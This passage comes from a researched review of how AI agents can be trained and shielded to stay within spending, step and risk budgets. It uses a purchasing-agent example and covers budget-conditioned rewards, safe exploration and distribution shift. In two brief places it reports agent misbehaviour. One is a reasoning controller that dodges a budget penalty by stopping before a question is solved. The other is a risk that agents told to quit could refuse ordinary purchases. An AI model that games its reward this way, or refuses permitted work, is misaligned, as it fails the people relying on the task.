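The bracket is the slack the agent had when it placed the order, €5,000. The new budget is €5,000 if nothing goes wrong and €50,000 plus €5,000, or €55,000, if the loss is coming. The probability-weighted average is €10,000. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that an agent that takes only affordable actions keeps its expected cost within the original limit.

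But the furniture maker would be surprised if its agent's budget rose to €55,000 after a disaster. The rule is correct only if the limit applies to the average rather than to each month. To keep every month within €10,000, the agent would have to refuse the order at the start, because the worst possible loss exceeds the budget.

Brahmanage and Kumar tested their method on 38 simulated tasks. In the three groups of tasks, it used an average of 57%, 67% and 81% of the limit. The Constrained Decision Transformer used 106%, 104% and 80%, though it also earned more reward in the first two groups. Results varied widely. On one button-pressing task, the new method used an average of 79% of the limit with a standard deviation of 210%, so some results must have been far above the limit. In small grid worlds where the best possible policy is known, the method matched that policy when the outcome of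 each action was certain, and earned slightly less reward when it wasn't. The researchers also trained agents on recorded ship movements in the Singapore Strait, where learning by trial and error would be too dangerous.

### Language models with budgets of steps, calls and tokens

The fullest test on language-model agents is the October 2026 study by Lamb and colleagues. They trained the 4-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 models, mainly on AppWorld, a set of everyday errands that an agent completes by writing code to operate simulated apps. The budget limited tokens, calls to the apps' software, or steps, where a step is one turn in which the agent sends a block of code. They also tested agents in BabyAI, a text-based grid world, with budgets of turns. They trained a separate policy for each combination of model, environment and resource, and each policy had to handle many different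 budgets.

The prompt stated the total budget, and the software reported what was left after every turn. For each AppWorld setting, Lamb and colleagues chose six training budgets based on how much a model trained only to complete tasks had used. That model would have met the lowest budget in only about 1% of runs. For the larger model, the six step budgets ranged from 10 to 29. In training, the agent attempted the same task eight times with the same budget, and the algorithm reinforced the attempts that scored above the group's average, so it compared attempts only with others that had the same budget.

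Telling the untrained models their budget did little. With a budget of 36 steps, more than any used in training, the larger model completed 37% of tasks within budget and the smaller one 19%. The larger model kept to its token budgets in fewer than half of runs. Training on task success alone helped, but the resulting model spent about the same whatever its budget. The better budget-based rewards produced models that completed more tasks within budget than either the untrained or the success-trained models. They also had higher natural compliance, meaning they stayed within budget more often without being cut off. No reward produced perfect compliance in every setting.

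The agents adapted to tighter step limits partly by making more app calls in each step. With 10 steps, the larger model made about 1.9 app calls per step under three of the better rewards, compared with 1.5 or 1.6 when it had 32 steps. The model trained only on task success made about one call per step regardless of the limit, although its prompt contained the same advice to combine calls. Agents used more steps and tokens with larger budgets, but the number of app calls depended mostly on task difficulty.

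### Which reward teaches the limit

Lamb and colleagues compared ten rewards that depend on the budget. In the table, *R* is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it fails, and *x* is its spending divided by its budget. σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. Λ is a penalty that training adjusts separately for each budget, raising it when more than 5% of runs exceed that budget. The last column shows *regret*, the average gap in percentage points between a method's rate of success within budget and the best rate among the ten at the same budget.

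| Name | Reward for a run | Reward for a success at 150% of budget | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | *R* − ½ × (excess share, at most 1) − Λ if over, with Λ at most ½ | 0.25 to 0.75 | 2.92 |
| Gate | *R* if within budget, 0 if over | 0 | 3.33 |
| Linear-Cost | *R* − min(1, *x*/2) | 0.25 | 3.75 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | *R* + 1 − 2σ(2 × max(*x* − 1, 0)) | 0.54 | 3.82 |
| Sigmoid | *R* − σ(2(*x* − 1)) | 0.27 | 4.31 |
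| Exp-Mag | *R* × exp(−2 × max(*x* − 1, 0)) | 0.37 | 4.32 |
| Gate-Neg | *R* if within budget, −1 if over | −1 | 6.00 |
| Rate | *R* − Λ if over, with Λ at most 1 | 0 to 1 | 7.46 |
| Trunc | *R*, but the software stops the run at the limit | the run never gets that far | 7.56 |
| Linear-Mag | *R* − ½ × (excess share, at most 1) | 0.75 | 14.01 |

The *excess share* is *x* − 1 when the agent exceeds its budget and zero otherwise. Under Linear-Mag, which did worst, a success keeps at least half its reward however far the agent exceeds its budget, so it always earns more reward than a failure within budget. Dual, which did best, adds the adjustable penalty to the same formula.

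Rate, which uses the adjustable penalty alone, did much worse, probably because training compares attempts within a group. If all eight attempts in a group fail and overspend, Rate gives them the same score, and the agent learns nothing from them. Dual gives higher scores to the attempts that overspent by less, so the agent still learns to spend less. This matters most early in training on tight budgets, when every attempt may fail.

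The small gaps near the top of the table mean little, because Lamb and colleagues trained most agents only once per setting. When they repeated the training for two of the rewards, success rates at middling budgets varied by a few points for Sigmoid-Gate and by about ten for Linear-Mag. Sigmoid-Gate had the best result at 20% of budgets, more than any other reward. Despite being a simple rule, Gate came within two points of the best result most often, at 40% of budgets.

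Gate and Trunc both give a score of zero for a task that the agent doesn't finish within budget, yet Gate's regret was less than half of Trunc's. They differ in what happens after the agent reaches the limit. Trunc stops the run, so the agent never practises beyond that point. The agent's compliance with training budgets is therefore automatic and doesn't show that it has learned to stop. Gate lets the run continue and scores it zero. If another attempt in the group succeeded within budget, the algorithm makes every action in the overspending run less likely, including those taken after the agent crossed the limit.

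Rewards that fall gradually with overspending also let an agent learn from a run that solves the task at 150% of budget, which is useful when no attempt has yet succeeded within budget. However, cutting runs off at the limit takes less computing time, and a developer can let an agent overspend freely only where overspending harms nobody.

Gate-Neg generally produced the highest natural compliance but gave up some success within budget. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose an agent near its limit has a chance *p* of finishing the task within budget if it continues, and will otherwise overspend. Stopping earns 0. Under Gate, continuing earns an average of *p*, so the agent should always continue. Under Gate-Neg, continuing earns an average of *p* − (1 − *p*), so the agent should stop unless *p* is above one half.

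Gate's behaviour is harmless for tokens if software cuts the agent off at the limit, but it would be dangerous for losses, because a principal with €1,000 left to lose doesn't want its agent to take every long shot. A stronger penalty would make the agent more careful. If overspending scored −19 instead of −1, the agent should continue only when its chance of staying within budget was above 95%, a threshold that resembles the confidence level in a VaR limit. Lamb and colleagues did not try penalties that large, and experience with constrained reinforcement learning suggests that such penalties might stop an agent from learning the task.

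*Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the same tendency to give up early in a system that controls how long a model reasons. Under a simple penalty for exceeding the budget, the controller could avoid being penalised by stopping before a question was solved. The paper's remedy is to also penalise wrong answers that leave much of the budget unused. This is reasonable for tokens, which have no value once the question is over. Applied to a risk budget, it would penalise a purchasing agent that failed to find timber but lost no money.

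### New budgets, harder tasks and an unfamiliar assistant

The better agents in Lamb and colleagues' study kept their advantage at AppWorld budgets they had not trained on. These included budgets between the training values for all three resources, and budgets above and below the training range for steps and app calls. The advantage also held on 417 harder tasks, some involving unfamiliar apps. On these tasks, the larger model's success rate continued to rise as its budget increased beyond 29 steps, the training maximum.

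The researchers then tested the agents, without further training, on ASTRA, a benchmark in which a personal assistant handles email, calendars, messages and contacts. Each of the 3,116 scenarios had a budget of 2 to 14 steps, and most of these budgets were tighter than any in training. The stronger rewards still generally led to more success within budget and higher compliance than no training or training on task success alone. Gate-Neg remained among the most compliant.

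ASTRA was somewhat familiar to the agents because Lamb and colleagues gave it the same code-writing interface as AppWorld and nearly the same instructions. They tested only step budgets on it, and both models came from one family. The results show that an agent can apply what it has learned about counting steps to new errands, but not that an agent trained on steps would keep to a budget in euros, because each policy handled only one resource.

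Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Any Budget*, give some evidence that an agent can follow a limit without seeing a running total. They trained models to answer questions using a limited number of searches. At first, they had the software report the remaining searches at every turn, and they prompted the model to consider whether another search was worthwhile. Later in training, they removed this help and gave the model only its total budget. They also trained the model more often on budgets at which it was doing badly, while still including the others.

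Training covered budgets of one to five searches, but accuracy kept rising with budgets of up to eight. On one set of questions, it rose from about 40% with five searches to 42% with eight, while the strongest competing method levelled off at around 37%. Across seven sets of questions with a budget of five, the trained model averaged 43% accuracy, compared with 23% for a method that tracked the budget using prompts alone. But the set-up prevents an agent from searching again once it has used its last search, so the results show how well the model used its budget, not whether it would have stopped on its own. Counting up to eight searches is also easier than tracking a budget over a month.

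### From certain costs to possible losses

Every budget in these language-model experiments limits a resource whose use is certain and visible. Each step uses exactly one unit of a step budget, and the software can report the exact remainder as soon as the agent has acted. An agent can also exceed a step budget by only one step at a time, so it always has a chance to notice and stop. Even so, Lin and colleagues found that agents are poor at forecasting how much more of a resource a task will use.

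None of these advantages apply to the purchasing agent's losses. The agent may not find out for months whether the hinge maker will go bankrupt, and a single order can use up the whole budget. A running total of actual losses would also miss the €7,000 deposit. To train the agent in the same way, the developer would need software that charges each order against the budget in advance, as Mohammadi's design does, and adds back whatever turns out to be safe. Lamb and colleagues leave uncertain costs, including monetary spending, to future work. They also say a strict budget requires a cut-off, even for the resources they tested.

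Few studies seem to train an agent to follow a variable limit on money lost. The closest examples come from automated trading, where the usual measure is *drawdown*, the percentage by which a portfolio has fallen from its highest value. Most of this work penalises drawdown instead of limiting it. *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions* (2026) subtracts a penalty proportional to the square of the drawdown, so a 20% fall is penalised four times as much as a 10% fall, and states that this is not constrained optimisation. *PPO-HRAP* (2026) penalises only new falls below the peak, and raises the penalty when an index of expected market volatility is high. Both penalties make an agent more risk-averse, but neither reward includes a maximum loss that the principal could set.

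*Learning Stock Trading Policies via Barycenter-Based Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a maximum drawdown. Before each trade, the system cautiously forecasts the portfolio's next value, using the average recent return minus a multiple of its usual variation. If the trade could break the limit, the system replaces it with one that should stay within it. Training also discourages such trades, so that the system has to replace fewer of them. Because the replacement step is what strictly enforces the limit, the method is closer to a shield than to an agent that adapts to whatever limit it receives.

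Drawdown also differs from the furniture maker's budget. Suppose a portfolio may fall no more than 10% from its peak, and it has fallen from €100,000 to €92,000. It can lose another €2,000, but if it recovers to €100,000, it can lose €10,000 again. The furniture maker's losses add up until the month ends, and later profits don't cancel them. An agent trained on drawdown could therefore learn to recover losses through further trades, which the furniture maker's budget doesn't allow.

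Limits on harm have a similar gap. In Safe RLHF, the developer fixes the limit on average harm during training, and the user cannot lower it.

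## Can an agent stay within its limit while it is still learning?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns the consequences of an action by taking it. In a simulation the losses aren't real, so the agent can exceed its budget thousands of times before it learns to stop. A purchasing agent that learns on the job spends the furniture maker's money while it is still making mistakes. Researchers call the problem of learning without exceeding the limit *safe exploration*. Constrained policy optimisation is designed to keep the agent within or close to its limit after every update, but it can't guarantee this.

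### One untried supplier

Suppose a new supplier offers cheap timber but wants €30,000 in advance, and the agent knows nothing else about it. The firm saves €3,000 if the supplier is honest and loses the €30,000 if it is a fraud.

The agent can't tell a fraudulent supplier from an honest one until it pays, so its probability of paying, *p*, has to be the same for both. This makes *p* both its chance of breaking its €10,000 limit if the supplier is a fraud and its chance of making the saving if the supplier is honest. An agent that must keep the chance of an overrun below 5% in either case can therefore accept fewer than one such offer in twenty. An agent that must never overrun has to refuse them all, so it never learns which suppliers were honest.

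A better training algorithm can't remove this dilemma, because both cases give it the same data. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) calls the task "hopeless" without assumptions. Methods for safe exploration differ mainly in where they get the missing knowledge.

### Working outwards from a safe choice

Sui and colleagues' method, SafeOpt, needs at least one choice that the developer already knows to be safe. It also assumes that similar choices have similar results, so that the result can't change faster than some known rate *L* as the choice changes. If *h* is the worst acceptable result, a new choice counts as safe when some choice already established as safe satisfies

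lowest plausible result of the safe choice − *L* × distance to the new choice ≥ *h*

Order sizes with a single supplier fit this rule. Suppose the firm accepts an average loss of up to €2,000 per order. Each extra euro ordered can add at most one euro of loss, so *L* is 1 and any order up to €2,000 is safe from the start. If the agent learns from several €2,000 orders that the average loss at that size is no more than €300, €1,700 of the limit is left, so orders up to €3,700 are safe. If the average loss at €3,700 is no more than €600, the agent can order up to €5,100.

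SafeOpt estimates a range of plausible results for each choice using a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that fits a curve to noisy measurements and gives the uncertainty at every point. Among the safe choices that might be the best or might show that further choices are safe, it tests the one whose result is most uncertain. Sui and colleagues prove that, with a probability the developer sets, every trial is safe and the method gets close to the best choice it can reach through safe steps.

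The agent may never find a better choice if the choices leading up to it are too risky to try. For example, if orders between €6,000 and €20,000 were too risky but the supplier insured anything larger, the agent would never discover the insurance. The guarantee also covers only the average result of each choice, not rare large losses.

In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause used a modified SafeOpt to tune two settings of a real drone's controller. Some of the 10,000 possible combinations were certain to cause a crash. The method found the best settings in 30 experiments without trying an unsafe combination. An ordinary optimiser would have begun with a combination that made the drone unstable.

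That success does not show that the guarantee held. The proof requires the developer to calculate how wide the range of plausible results must be, but Berkenkamp and colleagues used a common shortcut, a fixed multiple of the model's uncertainty. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, tested this shortcut in 10,000 simulated runs, and 2,862 of them included an unsafe trial. With a correctly calculated range, none did. But the calculation depends on a measure of how strongly the unknown function varies, and when the researchers entered a wrong value, 1,338 runs were unsafe, well above the guaranteed maximum of 100 (1%).

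Fiedler and colleagues say that no one can currently derive this measure from ordinary engineering knowledge. Their alternative relies only on *L* and a maximum measurement error, and it guarantees that every trial is safe if both figures are right. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) applies this method to a safety-critical problem in vehicles. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) keeps the original measure but estimates it from data. Conditions may also change after a choice has proved safe. In *Event-triggered safe Bayesian optimization on quadcopters* (2024), Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe handle this by returning to a safe backup controller and restarting exploration when results stop matching the model.

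The furniture maker can justify a value of *L* for changes in order size, but not for switching suppliers, because two timber merchants can have the same prices, stock and location even if one is a fraud.

### Keeping a way back

A different approach lets the agent try unfamiliar things as long as it can undo them. Sui and colleagues describe a 2012 method by Moldovan and Abbeel that allows only policies that let the agent recover, with high probability, from any state it visits. Later researchers trained a second policy for this purpose, either a *reset policy* that returns the system to its starting point after each attempt or a *recovery policy* that takes over when the main policy gets close to danger.

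The purchasing agent could follow the same principle by buying from new suppliers only with a right of return. With a 5% return fee, a trial order of €30,000 would then cost at most €1,500. The agent must know before it acts that it has a way back, and measuring irreversibility is difficult. A right of return from a fraudulent supplier is worthless. Sui and colleagues add that sometimes no policy guarantees a way back.

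### Starting from a cautious policy

The furniture maker can already buy timber cautiously by using its established suppliers. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) builds on a cautious policy of this kind. Before each action, its method, SOOPER, adds the loss so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further loss if the agent takes the action and then follows the cautious policy for the rest of the run. The agent takes the action if the total is below the budget; otherwise, the cautious policy takes over.

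Suppose the purchasing agent has lost €4,000 of its €10,000 and is considering an unusual order. If the order and a cautious rest of the month could together lose another €5,000, the agent may place it. If they could lose €7,000, it has to go back to its established suppliers.

The pessimistic estimate comes from several neural networks that each predict what will happen next. Where their predictions differ, the method raises the estimated cost. As the agent gathers data, the predictions converge, the estimates fall and more actions pass the test. The agent trains mostly inside this learned model of the world, where a run ends as soon as the cautious policy would have taken over. The agent then receives the reward that policy would have gone on to earn, so it learns to avoid a takeover whenever it can safely earn more.

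SOOPER stayed within its limits throughout training on five simulated tasks whose physics differed from those used to train the cautious policy. Wendl and colleagues also trained it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres. Across five repetitions, the car earned roughly twice the reward of the cautious policy, and its cost stayed within the limit. In most of the simulations, however, the reported cost is an average over 128 runs, so individual runs may have exceeded the limit.

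The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe, that the networks' uncertainty estimates are accurate, and that the agent can start again after each run. Wendl and colleagues leave learning without resets to future work, but a purchasing agent can't return to the start of the month. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) take a related approach. They draw a limited number of possible models of the world and require the agent to meet its limit in all of them. They report safe learning in simulation and on real robots, but a plan could still fail in a way that none of the sampled models includes.

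### Few violations or none

Theorists judge a learning algorithm partly by its *regret*, the total reward it gives up compared with the best policy that meets the limit. They add up its violations of the limit in a similar way. A typical result is that both totals grow no faster than the square root of the number of runs.

Suppose the purchasing agent's total overrun after *T* months is €2,000 × √*T*. The total is €2,000 after one month, €20,000 after 100 months and €200,000 after 10,000. The average overrun falls from €2,000 a month to €200 and then €20, so the agent is learning to comply. But the total keeps growing, and the agent broke its limit in the first month.

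Older results guaranteed even less. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that the older results for standard Lagrangian algorithms let caution in one round cancel a violation in another. An agent with a monthly limit of €10,000 that lost €18,000 and €2,000 in alternate months would have a total violation of zero, because it meets the limit on average. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, proved a square-root bound that doesn't allow this offsetting. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) does the same for an agent that repeatedly chooses between controllers.

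A guarantee of no violations at all requires more knowledge at the start. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, assume that the developer has a policy that satisfies the constraint with a margin ξ to spare. The agent works in two stages:

1. While it is unsure how safe this policy is, it runs the policy and collects data.
2. Once it is sure enough, it runs the policy with the highest optimistic estimate of reward, among those that satisfy the constraint even on a pessimistic estimate.

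The second stage is possible because the margin leaves room to mix a little untested behaviour into the safe policy. With high probability, every policy the agent runs satisfies the constraint, and the number of times it has to fall back on the safe policy grows only logarithmically.

Staying within the limit while learning reduces the agent's reward. The regret grows with √*K* / ξ, where *K* is the number of runs and ξ is the cautious policy's margin below the limit, and there is a further loss proportional to 1/ξ². Kitamura and colleagues cite a proof that some loss of this second kind is unavoidable in a simpler problem. If the furniture maker's cautious policy left a margin of €1,000 instead of €2,000, the second loss would quadruple. With no margin, the agent would have no room to try anything new.

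*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a compromise that allows limited violations during an initial estimation phase and none afterwards. If each policy in that phase exceeded the limit by up to €500 a month and the phase lasted 20 months, the total overrun would be at most €10,000. A principal could decide in advance whether to accept that.

Kitamura and colleagues constrain the expected total for each run, as Wendl and colleagues do. An agent could therefore go far over the furniture maker's limit in a single month and still count as having "no violation."

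### Robots that learn in simulation

Developers can avoid real losses by letting the agent explore a simulation. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (November 2026) reported a method that aims to keep the policy within its constraints even during simulated training, and they ran the resulting policies on real robots. At each update, the method looks for the change that would most improve the reward, then makes the closest change that would preserve safety according to its estimates.

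Mestres and colleagues prove that if the first policy is safe, then with high probability no later policy exceeds the limit by more than a margin made up of the systematic error in the algorithm's estimates and a sampling error that shrinks with more trial runs. If the first policy is unsafe, the violation falls towards the same margin. A developer who knew the margin could tighten the limit to compensate. The proof also covers limits on the probability of an accident during a run, which are closer to what a cautious principal wants than limits on average cost.

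They trained policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk, squat and crawl within limits such as a minimum or maximum body height, and for a small Crazyflie drone to fly between targets while avoiding obstacles. In simulation, the method broke the safety rules in far fewer runs than an ordinary, unconstrained reinforcement learning algorithm, while earning similar reward. On the squatting task, it was also safer than constrained policy optimisation and a Lagrangian method. An ordinary algorithm with a fixed safety penalty did about as well on that task, but only with the right penalty, which varied a lot between tasks. The policies worked on the physical robots without further training.

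The proof explains little of this success. For a policy with 100,000 parameters, the formula can require about 44 billion trial runs before each update, assuming that costs and their gradients never exceed 1, the tolerated sampling error is 0.01, and the chance of failure over 100 updates is 1%. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments used fewer runs than the formula requires and that they have no tight estimate of the systematic error. They also trained on a substitute cost, because learning tended to stall when they constrained the probability of an accident directly.

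All of the learning took place in simulation, so the physical robots did no exploring. The approach depends on the simulator including whatever could go wrong, so Mestres and colleagues varied friction, disturbances and sensor errors. A simulator for the purchasing agent would have to include convincing frauds. The firm's records would be no substitute, because they cover only the suppliers it has already used.

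### Language-model agents that can ask or quit

Language-model agents also do most of their trial and error in *sandboxes*, copies of real systems where mistakes harm nobody. Theory has begun to cover their training too. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, every policy its algorithm runs while learning from human feedback, including the slightly altered versions it uses to explore, is likely to stay within the limits.

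An agent keeps exploring after training ends. The purchasing agent, using a supplier's ordering system for the first time, may press "confirm" to find out whether it saves a draft or places an order. Its parameters don't change, but it is still learning an action's consequences by taking it, usually without a known safe choice to start from or a cautious policy written for that system.

A supervisor can supply knowledge the agent lacks. For example, the furniture maker's owner may know that the new timber merchant has cheated a neighbour. This works only if the agent recognises that it is unsure and the supervisor knows more. If nobody is available, the agent can still quit.

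*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents would do so. Twelve models each received 144 tasks involving tools such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks. The instructions were harmless but left out something important. One language model simulated the tools and tried to create situations where the agent was likely to fail. A second model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

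Each model worked under three prompts. The first didn't mention quitting, the second allowed the agent to quit, and the third required it to quit if it could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. Compared with the first prompt, the third raised safety by 0.39 on average and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The second raised safety by 0.17. The table compares the first and third prompts for six of the models.

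| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks quit under the strictest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.02 → 2.23 | 1.06 → 1.05 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 → 1.87 | 1.18 → 0.87 | 58% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.90 → 1.56 | 1.05 → 0.90 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.86 → 1.15 | 1.07 → 1.13 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 1.80 → 2.13 | 1.98 → 1.92 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 → 0.43 | 0.79 → 0.83 | 1% |

Helpfulness fell slightly on average, but the change differed between proprietary and open models. The six proprietary models gained 0.64 in safety and lost about 0.10 in helpfulness. The six open models became slightly more helpful on average, but most of them hardly ever quit. GPT-5 was already much safer than the others without the option to quit. With it, GPT-5 was almost as safe as Claude 4 Sonnet, while quitting far less and helping far more. Quitting seems most useful to an agent that can't otherwise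 handle the situation well.

Bonagiri and colleagues infer that agents mostly quit tasks they would have got wrong anyway. That is plausible for tasks chosen because they were risky, but the study included no routine tasks, so it couldn't measure how often agents quit needlessly. A purchasing agent can almost never rule out negative consequences, so under the strictest prompt it might refuse to buy anything. Qwen3-32B, which scored the runs, was also one of the twelve models tested. The study changed only the prompt, so it doesn't show whether training could teach an agent to quit at the right moments.

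Quitting is also safest before the agent has made a commitment. If it quits after paying for timber but before arranging delivery, the firm's money is still at risk.

### Spending part of the budget to learn

An agent that never risks anything on a new supplier will miss good ones, so using part of a risk budget to gain information can make sense. Suppose the purchasing agent thinks there is a 20% chance that the new timber merchant is a fraud, and that a fraud would have a 50% chance of delivering each small order to win trust. The agent places trial orders of €500 and stops at the first loss, so it can lose at most €500 on the trials.

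The chance of fraud falls from 20% to 11% after one successful delivery and to 3% after three. Three trials cost less than €90 on average, while every full order saves €3,000. Whether the agent may then pay €30,000 in advance depends on how the firm measures risk. A 95% VaR limit of €10,000 would allow it because the chance of a loss is below 5%, but a 95% CVaR limit of the same amount would not, because the average loss over the worst 5% of cases would be about €18,000.

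The calculation also depends on how frauds behave. If they always deliver small orders, the agent learns nothing from the trials, and the chance of fraud stays at 20%. The agent may do better to pay for a credit report or spend an hour checking references. Either would use some of its resource budget but none of its risk budget.

Some training methods instead give the agent extra room to explore. In *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) loosen the limit early in training, because a simulated robot held strictly to it from the start may settle for a roundabout route. They then tighten it towards the true limit, and report higher rewards than other methods under the same final limit. This is reasonable in a simulator, but an agent that learns with the furniture maker's money has to pay for any trial orders out of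 the €10,000.

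## Does learned compliance hold in conditions training did not cover?

An agent that stays within its limit throughout training has shown only that it can do so in the conditions of its training. After a distribution shift, as *When Environments Shift* (2026) warns, safety guarantees for the training data may no longer hold. For the furniture maker's purchasing agent, at least six things could change:

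| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| How the world responds | A supplier that always accepted returns starts refusing them |
| What actions cost | The return fee rises from 5% to 30% |
| The task | An agent trained to buy timber has to book freight |
| The size of the limit | The firm cuts the budget from €10,000 to €2,000 |
| The length of the job | A month of buying becomes a year-long project |
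| The stakes | An agent trained on €100 orders places orders of €1 million |

The agent can know about some of these changes in advance. It can read a new limit in its instructions, and software can report a new fee, but a supplier may stop accepting returns without warning. Visible changes seem easier to handle. Agents trained on a suitable range of budgets can follow budgets between those used in training, and *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same ability in a language model that takes a target level of risk as an input. Results for new tasks are mixed. The agents that Lamb and colleagues trained stayed fairly compliant on unfamiliar errands, but the cost forecasts that Lin and colleagues studied transferred poorly.

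### How small errors add up

Suppose the developer trains the agent in a simulator that is almost right. At every step, the simulator's probabilities for what happens next differ from the real ones by at most 1%, measured by *total variation*, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two give to any event. A job has 50 steps, and each step costs between nothing and €1,000. The following calculation limits how much more the same policy could lose on average in reality than in the simulator:

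1. Both versions of the job start in the same situation, so the expected cost of the first step is the same.
2. Each move to the next step can shift at most 1% of the probability to different situations. After *t* moves, at most *t*% has shifted.
3. In those situations, a step can cost up to €1,000 more. The step after *t* moves therefore adds at most *t* × 1% × €1,000, or €10 × *t*.
4. Over 50 steps, the total is €10 × (0 + 1 + … + 49) = €10 × 1,225 = €12,250.

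An error of 1% per step could make an agent that lost nothing in the simulator appear to lose, on average, more than its €10,000 budget.

This is a version of a standard result called the simulation lemma. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that it overstates the damage, because it keeps shifting 1% of the whole probability even after some has already shifted. At least 0.99ᵗ of the probability stays in place after *t* moves, so the extra cost is at most

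€1,000 × sum of (1 − 0.99ᵗ) for *t* from 0 to 49 = €10,501

Their proof concerns rewards, but the same argument applies to costs. The lower figure is still over budget, and a simple case reaches it exactly. In the simulator, the agent's ordering account is secure and no order loses money. In reality, after each order there is a 1% chance that a fraudster takes over the account, and every order after that loses €1,000.

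The damage is so large because the takeover is permanent. If someone restored the account within five orders, each takeover would cost at most €5,000, and the average extra loss would be at most 49 × 1% × €5,000, or €2,450. An agent that stopped after its first unexplained loss would lose even less, but it would have had no chance to learn this in a simulator where orders never lose money.

The length of the job matters almost as much. The worst average loss is €438 over ten orders and 24 times that over 50. Errors in the cost of actions add up more slowly. If each step cost €50 more than in training, 50 steps would cost €2,500 more.

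These figures are upper limits, and most shifts do less harm. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar limit on the chance of a violation:

P(violation) ≤ α + *L* × δ

Here α is the chance under the old conditions, δ is the size of the shift, and *L* is how sensitive safety is to that shift. The formula assumes that a small change in conditions has a small effect. That is reasonable when timber prices rise gradually, but not when an honest supplier starts to cheat.

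### Treating patients the agent has never met

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) measures how well compliance holds when conditions differ from those in training, using a simulation of diabetes care. The agent recommends insulin doses and meals to keep a patient's blood glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Patients differ in how strongly they respond to insulin and how quickly they absorb food, and the agent can't observe these traits directly.

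The study covered eight constrained learning algorithms, including constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and a Lagrangian method called PPO-Lag. Combining these with three types of diabetes (type 1 with an insulin pump, and type 2 with and without one) and three age groups (children, adolescents and adults) gave 72 settings. The researchers trained each policy on one simulated patient in one-day runs, then tested the policies, without further training, on nine unseen patients for each type of diabetes over seven simulated days.

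Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on the training patients, keeping glucose in range more than 80% of the time and an index of clinical risk below 5. All seven missed both targets on the unseen patients. Their time in range fell by between 8 and 13 percentage points. The average fall was about 10 points, or two and a half hours a day, though the longer runs may account for part of it. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, had already failed on the training patients.

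Training on a single patient is a severe test. Kwon and colleagues chose it because real patient data are scarce and they wanted to stop the agent from memorising many patients. The result shows that meeting a constraint in training is weak evidence that an agent will meet it with unfamiliar patients, but an agent trained on hundreds of patients might not fail.

The researchers then added a shield that checks each recommendation in three steps:

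1. It takes the insulin doses that the policy rates most highly and pairs each with every possible meal size.
2. It forecasts the patient's glucose for each combination.
3. If a forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or rises too high, it makes the policy much less likely to choose that combination.

The threshold of 80 is 10 above the clinical limit of 70, which leaves a margin for forecast errors. If the forecast is too high by more than 10 in at most 5% of cases, an action that passes the check keeps glucose above 70 at least 95% of the time. When glucose is below 60, a fixed rule blocks insulin and gives the patient carbohydrates without waiting for a forecast. The forecasting model adjusts to each patient using recent readings, while the policy's parameters stay fixed.

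The table shows the percentage of time in range for five of the algorithms. The figures in brackets are the changes the shield produced, in percentage points.

| Algorithm | Training patients | Unseen patients, no shield | Unseen, shield: type 1 | Unseen, shield: type 2 with pump | Unseen, shield: type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3 | 76.7 | 85.5 (+4.7) | 95.1 (+13.5) | 80.0 (+5.2) |
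| PPO-Lag | 85.3 | 75.2 | 85.6 (+8.1) | 93.0 (+14.2) | 81.8 (+4.5) |
| CRPO | 84.9 | 74.5 | 83.8 (+7.8) | 86.5 (+8.0) | 85.6 (+11.8) |
| CUP | 89.4 | 77.7 | 73.3 (−0.2) | 80.2 (+4.2) | 84.5 (+3.7) |
| PCPO | 36.7 | 38.8 | 35.1 (−0.1) | 43.6 (+2.0) | 45.1 (+2.9) |

The study's headline gain of 13% to 14% for strong algorithms applies only to type 2 patients with a pump. In a separate test that pooled all three types, the gains were 3.5 points for CPO and 5.6 for PPO-Lag.

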